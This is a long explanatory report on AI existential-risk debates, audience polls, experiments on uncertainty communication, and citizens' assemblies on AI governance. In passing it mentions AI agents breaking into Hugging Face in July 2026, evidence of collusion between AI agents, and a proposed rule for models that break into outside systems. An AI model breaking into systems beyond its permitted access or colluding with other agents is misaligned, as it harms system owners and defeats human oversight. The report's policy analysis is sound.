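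Suppose instead that everyone voted twice and both teams were equally persuasive, each winning over one in ten of the people who started on the other side. The motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, ending at about 64%, which matches the published result. A side that starts with a large majority has more supporters to lose, so a small fall in its vote does not mean it argued worse.

In that example, 10% of the audience changed sides. Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% had changed their opinions, but 3% was the net shift. The share of people who changed sides could be 3% or much higher. About 92% had said before the debate that they were open to changing their minds.

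Scoring by the shift in votes also invites tactical voting, since supporters can vote for the other side at the start and for their own at the end. A writer for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, raised this possibility about a 2016 debate on the motion "Don't Trust The Promise of AI". The writer also recalled the double negative confusing people in the audience, some of whom may have voted the wrong way the first time.

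The Munk motion was easier to follow but gave no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 2% could reasonably have voted either way. A vote against it could also mean agreement with either of its two opponents, who disagreed with each other. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but people would keep it docile, while Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time.

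Von Wendt, who calls himself heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, speculates that LeCun gained from looking moderate beside Mitchell. His summary at first gave 10–50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio wrote to tell him that the figure was an estimate for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a research workshop. If someone who studied the recording could confuse the two, people in the hall may have done so too.

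### A book talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, he talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Soares then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

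Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. The main question was the one AI Impacts had asked AI researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that companies would continue largely unimpeded, and gave seven ranges as answer choices.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people chose a higher range and six chose a lower one. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only stay the same or change by a large step.

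| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The people who knew least changed their views the most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them or they were less able to spot the weak ones. The groups were also tiny, since the 60% is nine people and the fall among experts comes from two.

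Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have underestimated how much they had known beforehand, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they were.

People also became surer of their answers, especially newcomers, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be so, but a good speaker can make an audience more worried and more certain even if the speaker is wrong.

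The survey had no control group, so it can show that opinion moved during the evening but not which part of the evening moved it. A group that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture would have shown how much opinions drift when people answer twice. Another group could have heard LeCun for an hour, and its estimates might have fallen. Social pressure may have contributed to the change, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, although the survey was anonymous.

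The audience was also unusually worried from the start. Its median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would have been about four points instead of six.

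### What a counterargument does

The Munk audience became slightly more sceptical and the Harvard audience more worried. The events differed in too many ways to say why, but one possible reason is that the Munk audience heard two experts make the opposing case, while at Harvard a moderator raised objections for Soares to answer.

An informal poll offers some support for this. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument that AI was dangerous, and answered again. In the first round, which had 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.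 The average rise was only about 1.3 percentage points.

The pollsters call their work "small and scrappy", and they compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigned groups. Their results also give reason for caution about audience reactions in general. One of the 11 arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, yet respondents rated it the third most compelling reason to think that AI threatened humanity.

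The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. One reader of the results pointed out that it cited experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while respondents' own estimates averaged 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate.

The same estimate of AI risk can reassure one listener and frighten another. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear such estimates as a safety alarm, as airline passengers would if Boeing's head of safety said its next aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. A witness who gives a 5% estimate could add whether that is higher or lower than most people expect, and whether anyone would accept the same risk from an aircraft.

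All these reactions came within minutes or hours. Forecasters who argued for months barely converged. Members of citizens' assemblies, who can question experts over several days, may change their views differently.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

At the Munk Debate, Mitchell argued that worrying about extinction takes attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The *Nature* editorial that Price quotes made the same complaint that month, telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords committee that called concerns about existential risk exaggerated also warned against letting them distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

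*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each premise of the causal claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In one version of the claim, such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then cause the distraction. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which led to more worry about extinction. It also questions why extra investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract people by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation, but questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

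Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

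Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

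The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
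| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because anyone who runs many tests will get some striking results by luck. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the first row shows a clear effect, and it goes against the distraction argument.

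Only the sixth row supports the argument. In Study 2, people who read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is possible. The two studies' results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one present harm rather than all of them. Either difference from Study 3 might have affected the result.

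People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe. Hoes told her university that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). Her statement is more careful than the article's title and fits the mixed results better.

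The experiments leave the strongest version of the distraction argument largely untested, because participants can rate every danger highly without having to choose among them. A committee has limited time, and an afternoon spent on extinction is not available for wrongful arrests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

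Examples from institutions are mixed on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. The second International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy, but Blumenthal turned a warning about extinction into a question about jobs. A proper test would count hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after extinction became a prominent subject, and would still have to separate the effect of talking about extinction from the effect of ChatGPT.

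Some people object to the priority given to extinction risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, which would be about 9% of the public. They mentioned climate change particularly often, so AI's present harms are only one of the concerns that people rank above extinction.

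Campaigners may also find it more useful to talk about present harms than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which has a stake in how campaigns frame AI risk. If the argument is right, even people who care mainly about extinction have a reason to keep talking about present harms.

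### Ranges, caveats and open conflict

Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that the effect on trust depends largely on how they express the uncertainty.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a number, for example 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a numerical range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read a verbal caveat that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Higher scores in the table mean more trust.

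| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

In four experiments with 4,249 participants, expressing a number's uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread), while a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range but fell by 0.21 with a caveat. Calling the number "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers did not notice that the word meant the number was uncertain.

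Van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment. Readers who saw that the rate was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", recognised that it was less certain but trusted it about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 10,519 people and statistics about COVID-19. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

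This result is encouraging for an official who wants to publish a range. It also held for immigration, a divisive subject. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted a migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it.

These results may not carry over to extinction from AI. Unemployment is a present fact that a statistics office measures by an agreed method, and the top of the unemployment range was only 10% higher than the bottom. The clerk's range for extinction from AI went up to 12%, which was 48 times the bottom. More importantly, the clerk's range describes disagreement between people, not the error in one measurement. Readers who realise this may respond as people do to open conflict between experts.

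Open conflict among experts seems to be riskier for trust than agreement that something is uncertain. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which people read either that half of experts thought aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it, or that all experts agreed the link was uncertain. People tended to find the source less credible when the experts were in conflict. But the review also cites a study in which people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers pointed out the uncertainties in a piece of research than when the scientists who did the research pointed them out. People may have seen the outside criticism as a sign that science was working properly.

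The actions officials propose also affect trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian study in which people read that scientists disagreed about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions. A committee might report that experts are divided over AI and still recommend tests, though a boil-water notice imposes much less on people than a ban on superintelligence.

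Audiences may need help using Goldman's evidence about experts' interests. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* found that disagreement from a second scientist could substantially change how much participants trusted the first scientist and believed the claim. Participants paid relatively little attention to conflicts of interest, except in a third study, when they judged how much to trust the dissenting scientist. If an organiser introduces a speaker as a professor without mentioning the company that pays them, listeners may not ask about such ties.

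Van der Bles and colleagues accept that people can reasonably rely less on a number once they learn it is uncertain, and an estimate of extinction risk deserves less trust than an unemployment rate. A good way to state uncertainty would lower trust in an uncertain number without making people dismiss everyone who works on the subject.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how the public responds to different levels of expert disagreement about extinction from AI. Among the closest, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed increased support for beneficial uses of AI. *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults received information about AI's risks from one of six sources,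 including scientists, governments and AI companies, but it did not present experts disagreeing with each other.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of the clerk's three summaries: the consensus sentence, the range or the named positions. They could then ask readers how much they trust the experts, what they think most experts believe, and whether they would support compulsory tests or a ban.

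## What citizens' assemblies on AI have done

Kestin and Soares found that the Harvard audience's estimates of the risk rose after a single evening. A citizens' assembly usually lasts several days. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, says more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums have taken place worldwide. Several have discussed AI, but no organiser seems to have asked members chosen by lot whether AI could end humanity or how fast companies should develop it.

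### From 7,000 letters to 20 proposals

A citizens' assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, describes how the organisers selected its members. They sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers drew 40 members from this group.

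The organisers weighted the draw so that the assembly would resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex, education and political views. For example, people with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but 37.5% of the assembly. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics organisers include. About 2.5% of the people who got a letter volunteered, and these volunteers may have been more or less worried about AI than everyone else. The questionnaire had asked about those worries, but the organisers did not use them as criteria for the draw.

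On the first day, members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day they questioned experts, then wrote down the most important issues in small groups and voted on them, which left eight clusters. On the third day they cut these to five, and five groups each wrote objectives for one issue. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them and voted where members disagreed. Members watched the final wording being written on a large screen.

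A deliberative poll also uses briefing material, small groups and sessions with experts, but its members answer the same survey before and after deliberating instead of writing proposals. The result is the change in their answers.

### Who chooses the question and the experts

Members usually hear about a dispute between experts only if the organisers include it in the question or briefing material, or choose speakers who will raise it. In Switzerland, Salathé helped to organise the assembly and spoke on both of the first two days. His introduction covered AI's history, how it works, what resources it needs, and models that anyone can use. The politicians discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's digital independence. The EPFL AI Center's account mentions no session in which experts took opposing positions on loss of control.

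Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They could tell if a speaker was pushing an opinion, but a missing argument is much harder to notice. In one proposal, they called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among their examples of possible recipients. This may be innocent, since 57% of questionnaire respondents already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly. But critics would have objected if a campaign group had hosted an assembly that recommended more money for the group, and a university should meet the same standard.

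### What the panels discussed

| Forum | Participants | Convener | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 | Connected by Data, a non-profit | Events around the Bletchley summit |
| Belgian citizens' panel, February–April 2024 | 60, over three weekends | Foreign ministry | The EU's direction on AI |
| Stanford and Meta forum, October 2024 | About 900, in five countries | Stanford University and Meta | How AI agents should treat users |
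| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40, over four days | EPFL AI Center | AI in general |
| Snohomish County assembly, Washington state | 40, over three weekends | County government | The county's own use of AI |

The UK panel came closest to the dispute in time and place. While governments and invited experts discussed extreme risks from the most advanced models at the Bletchley summit, the panel's members attended the AI Fringe, a separate programme of events. Its organisers wanted to broaden the conversation beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI safety and to include groups that such discussions usually leave out (AI Fringe, 2023).

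Officials could have told a panel about a UK government paper on AI in 2030, which says there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though many experts think it highly unlikely. Panel members could then have asked how many experts hold that view and how unlikely they think the threat is.

Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs, the country's foreign ministry, says it chose AI as the theme because it had become such a hot topic. Agence Europe (2024) reports that the 60 members were recruited through 16,000 invitations. They heard speakers from universities and business and approved nine key messages. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) sets out the messages in *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. They cover subjects such as work, education, monopolies, deepfakes and global agreements. None names existential risk.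 The closest is the last, in which the members ask for a "human in the loop" as AI develops.

The Belgian members did consider large-scale danger. Their introduction includes a poem by one of them, Jonny, which compares AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom. Jonny also writes that "a world without AI is gone", and the rest of the text is similarly about how to live with AI rather than whether to build more of it. According to the Press Club in Brussels, the members' notable concerns included the environment and deepfakes, which they thought EU policy did not address sufficiently.

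They handled one uncertain forecast sensibly. They repeated an estimate, which they credited to the International Monetary Fund, that 7% of jobs will disappear, but said specialists have no accurate forecast yet. They then asked for training and help with changing careers, which would be useful whether the true figure was 3% or 15%. A panel on extinction would find it harder to avoid choosing between estimates, because a pause in AI development might make sense at one estimate but not at another.

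The Stanford and Meta forum had the strongest research design. About 1,000 people who did not deliberate also answered the surveys, so researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from other changes over the same period. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, describes 19 proposals on how AI agents should behave. One issue was whether an agent should remember a user's preferences by default. Participants mostly wanted agents to ask first and to be open about the tasks they carried out.

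Participants could say how an agent should treat them, but the forum's themes did not include extinction or the option of holding back. This left little room for the view that Meta should not build more capable agents yet. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* warns that citizens' juries can be drawn into frameworks set from above and end up affirming a technology instead of reshaping it. A company runs that risk when it asks the public only how its product should behave.

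Deliberation made people more favourable to AI in several of the forum's five countries, and the Swiss members also finished with a better opinion of it. The material people are given may matter as much as the time they spend on it. The forum's participants learned about helpful assistants and privacy settings, whereas the Harvard audience heard about superintelligence and became more worried, so the favourable shifts don't show that people stop worrying about AI once they understand it.

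Snohomish County's assembly had the narrowest task. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that its members each spent at least 25 hours on the work, more than 1,000 hours in total, and approved 35 recommendations. A good reason to ask an assembly about a county's own offices is that the county can carry out the recommendations.

The closest thing to a citizens' assembly on extinction from AI was a five-week inquiry into whether AI seriously threatens humanity, which the Canadian group Project Save the World began in October 2025. Members studied at home before each weekly discussion. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the inquiry as an example of how citizens' assemblies work, but its members had signed themselves up. People who volunteer to study AI risk for five weeks are probably more worried about it than most people, so their conclusions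 don't show what a cross-section of the public would decide.

### Why extinction was missing

A lack of public concern can't fully explain the omission. In the Swiss questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses and 50% for biased decisions.

In a question about policy priorities that let people choose two answers, about 40% of respondents chose preventing "uncontrolled or dangerous AI". That share is estimated from the option's 21.3% of all answers, given that data protection received 36.4% of answers and was chosen by 68% of respondents. Yet the assembly's final proposals include one on labels for human-made work and one on money for sports clubs and theatres, but none on keeping control of very advanced AI.

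Members did keep the concern in the preamble, where they wrote "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own. But they had not made it one of their five issues, so no group had the task of turning it into a proposal.

Assemblies probably tend to drop unfamiliar dangers when they narrow a long list. Members can draw on their own lives to discuss jobs or scams, but they depend on experts to discuss loss of control, and the Swiss programme gave them little information about it. Members who want to make practical proposals may also pass over a danger that their government can't deal with alone. For example, Switzerland can set up a federal AI office but can't make an American company stop training a model.

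*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI (2025)* offers a psychological explanation, "existential fatigue", in which people disengage from risks that seem remote because they already have too much to think about. The Swiss figures count against this as the main cause, since most people had not disengaged when someone asked them directly. (Fear of uncontrollable AI is not the same as fear of extinction, however, and many of them may have been thinking of something much milder.)

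Most of these forums also met before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An organiser starting now would find it harder to leave loss of control off the programme.

### Proposals for an assembly on the pace of AI

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in wording may explain much of the spread. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls give only broad indications of what people might think of particular proposals. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down has not had to say what they would give up, or what they would do if China did not slow down.

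The best-known advocate of putting such questions to an assembly is Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for involving randomly chosen citizens in AI policy. By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time to begin with the full process of national assemblies leading to a global one. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages at different speeds:

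- AI chatbots consult hundreds of millions of users, and AI models draft a statement of what people want from the technology within months.
- People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve, change or replace it.

Some small pilots exist. In one from 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for a model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans, and the model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard version. But the first stage would give AI companies control of the tool that asks the questions and summarises the answers. Landemore accepts that this is a problem and adds that, according to an investigation by *The Economist*, AI models often express more extreme values than the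 average person in any of 88 countries. The first stage would also leave out people who avoid chatbots.

Landemore answers that many constitutions began by excluding women, and that later generations corrected this. That defence is reasonable for an imperfect draft on privacy or education, but much weaker for extinction, because a mistake there would leave no later generation to correct it. The sample questions in the August essay cover what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it, but not how much risk people would accept.

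A second essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), came a month later and deals directly with the pace of development. Landemore wrote it with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and a co-author of the 2023 article. It starts from Amodei's call for companies to slow down, which did not end the race. The essay explains this as a "stag hunt", a game theory situation in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Hunters stay if they trust the others and otherwise leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

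According to this account, companies and countries would slow down if they could be confident that their rivals were doing the same. This requires a way to check and a witness all sides believe. Outside evaluators could check, but the companies would hire them and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

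Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on the risk of catastrophe, which the experts disagree about. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, while winning the race is worth 12 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. At the worried expert's 20% risk, winning is worth 9.6 on average, so the company would rather slow down with the others. At the sceptical expert's 0.1%, winning is worth almost 12, so the company would race even if it trusted every rival to slow down. An assembly could help companies that would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, but not companies that would race anyway.

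Even the first company should hold back only if it is more than 96% confident that the others will too, assuming that slowing down alone is worth nothing and that any company that races is sure to win. The assembly's members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so this confidence would still depend largely on the evaluators. A global assembly would also need members from China who could speak freely, and the US government would have to believe that they could.

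The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with a more modest aim, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, which was first held in Geneva in July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes the dialogue as the means of turning the UN scientific panel's evidence into direction for policymakers. The campaign's interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which ran the UK People's Panel. By September the campaign had sent the UN practical recommendations for the next dialogue and begun work on a toolkit for local assemblies.

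The citizens' track has many supporters and an existing process to join, so it looks more achievable than a new world assembly. But its stated goals concern local decisions, sustainable development and people's experiences of AI. Unless someone adds extreme risks to the toolkit, local assemblies will probably leave them out again.

Others want permanent assemblies. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Edinburgh recommended a standing UK assembly on AI and society. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) reported that the inquiry recommended a global assembly whose members would serve for at most two or three years and spend several hours a week on it. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that a global assembly was already being set up, though it would begin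 with climate change.

### Citizens set the limit, experts estimate the risk

The strongest reason to involve citizens is that research on AI cannot show how much risk a society should accept. A surgeon can estimate the chance that an operation will go wrong, but the patient decides whether to have it. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* asks what level of existential risk, if any, people should accept in order to develop advanced AI. It notes that experts drew up the Asilomar principles, an influential set of guidelines from 2017, without broad public input. A citizens' assembly could tell New York's council which risks the public should accept, which OpenAI did not do.

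In the earlier formula, experts can estimate the chance of catastrophe and the share of it that a measure would remove. The size of the loss, L, depends partly on how much people care about future generations. If an assembly raised L from 100 to 1,000, the expensive measure would be worthwhile when the risk exceeded 0.5%, instead of 5%. Hinton and LeCun are no better qualified than anyone else to choose between those two values of L.

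In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) describes in detail one way the work might be divided. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would spend three months learning about AI, then select three "constitutions", documents setting out the values an AI model should follow. To win federal contracts, companies would have to train a model on one of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test how models behaved under each constitution and could reconvene the council if AI's abilities changed.

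That example also shows how hard it is to separate facts from values. Before the council chose among the proposed constitutions, the government body would check that they did not "pose undue risks". Officials would therefore be making a value judgement about which risks are undue. The council's training material would also come from experts in government and industry, some of whom might work for the companies whose constitutions the council was considering.

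Expert disagreement makes the division harder still. Suppose an assembly decides that governments should act if the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave 3%, and a quarter gave 12% or more. Governments would therefore act if the rule required a quarter of experts to be above the limit, but not if it required half. The outcome also depends on who counts as an expert, since the median superforecaster gave only 0.38%.

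Citizens would therefore have to decide what to do when experts disagree, as well as how much risk to accept. They could reasonably do this, because how many worried experts should trigger precautions depends partly on whether people would rather risk a false alarm or a missed disaster. Price illustrates this kind of choice with emergency rooms and courts. Members could also ask for separate estimates under different policies, because an expert's estimate may change if governments regulate.

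A citizens' assembly has time to examine expert disagreement properly. *Democratic AI is Possible (2024)* sketches a UK assembly of 100 people who would deliberate for 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion, whereas a member of Congress usually gets five minutes to question witnesses. In 60 hours, assembly members could apply Goldman's test of whether each expert can answer the other's objections, and call both experts back when the answers were unclear. Without having to settle who was right about extinction, they would need to understand the dispute well enough to choose a sensible rule for acting while it remains unresolved.

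### What a climate assembly can show

In 2019 and 2020, France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot for seven weekends to find fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They produced 149 proposals, many detailed and technical, which shows that ordinary people can do more than express general concerns.

The government had already set the target for France's climate convention, and climate scientists broadly agreed about the cause and the danger, so the members did not have to settle a scientific dispute. The convention shows that citizens can work out how to share the burden of reaching a goal. It is much weaker evidence that they could set the goal themselves while leading scientists disagreed about whether there was a danger.

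The convention also took more than eight months, and evidence about AI could become outdated in that time. If an assembly had started in February 2026 with the second International AI Safety Report, its evidence on collusion between AI agents would have been outdated by July.

An assembly could set limits before an emergency but should not try to manage one. For example, members might decide that if a model breaks into outside systems, its developer must stop training it until independent investigators have reported. Officials could apply that rule within days, and the assembly could later review whether they had followed it. A standing assembly would make this easier because its members would already know the subject. The limits would still need regular revision, since members cannot anticipate everything a new model might do.

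Organisers can steer an assembly through their choice of subjects, as the AI panels show, even if they don't tell members what to think. One remedy is to have worried and sceptical experts approve the briefing together, with each side choosing some of the speakers. Researchers who think present harms deserve priority should also have a say, or the organisers will have decided what matters before the members arrive. Members also need the right to call their own witnesses and change the question. A Swiss group that noticed the 63% figure could then have asked for a session on loss of control.

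Governments can also ignore the result. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected three of them, and his government weakened others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that argues for assemblies, says the government implemented more than 60% of the proposals, but in early 2021 the assembly's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Both figures could be accurate if the 60% includes proposals that the government adopted only in part.

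Macron's promise still made it easier for the members and the press to show where he had fallen short. In the hypothetical UK assembly, the government would make a smaller commitment to respond publicly to the main recommendations. For an assembly on the pace of AI, AI companies would also need to make a commitment, because they decide when to train the next model unless a law restricts them.

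## What effect the forums have had on law and policy

A law can stop a company from training a model, which a hearing or a citizens' assembly cannot do. By early December 2026 neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law aimed at preventing loss of control over AI, although both had heard a great deal about the risk. California had passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, but only after its governor vetoed a stronger bill.

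### Five kinds of effect

A forum can affect the law in at least five ways, and success in one often comes without success in the next.

| Effect | What changes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lawmakers spend time on the risk | More hearings, letters and investigations |
| Framing | Lawmakers describe the problem differently | New terms in speeches, titles and questions |
| Bill text | A proposed law takes up an idea | Matching wording or mechanisms |
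| Enactment | A bill becomes law | A final vote and a signature |
| Enforcement | Companies act differently because of the law | Reports, fines, court orders or changed plans |

Hawley's investigation of OpenAI shows how much the first three can differ. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, his opening letter to Altman in September 2026 mentioned three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. At his hearing three weeks later, he set extinction aside to discuss who pays for damage, and his proposed bill deals with hacking. Warnings of extinction may have helped put AI on his agenda without shaping what he wanted to do about it.

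The causes of policy changes are hard to separate because so many events happened within a few weeks. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI lobbied congressional offices for national rules the next day, and Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Sanders held his closed briefing on 16 September and announced his bill a week later. The White House accord followed on 29 September and Hawley's hearing on 30 September, five weeks before an election. Newspapers covered all of these events, and any of them might explain a senator's sudden interest in AI.

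In one case, people close to the negotiations said that Coxon's resignation was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Coxon did not testify in New York until October, so the press made him influential before any forum invited him.

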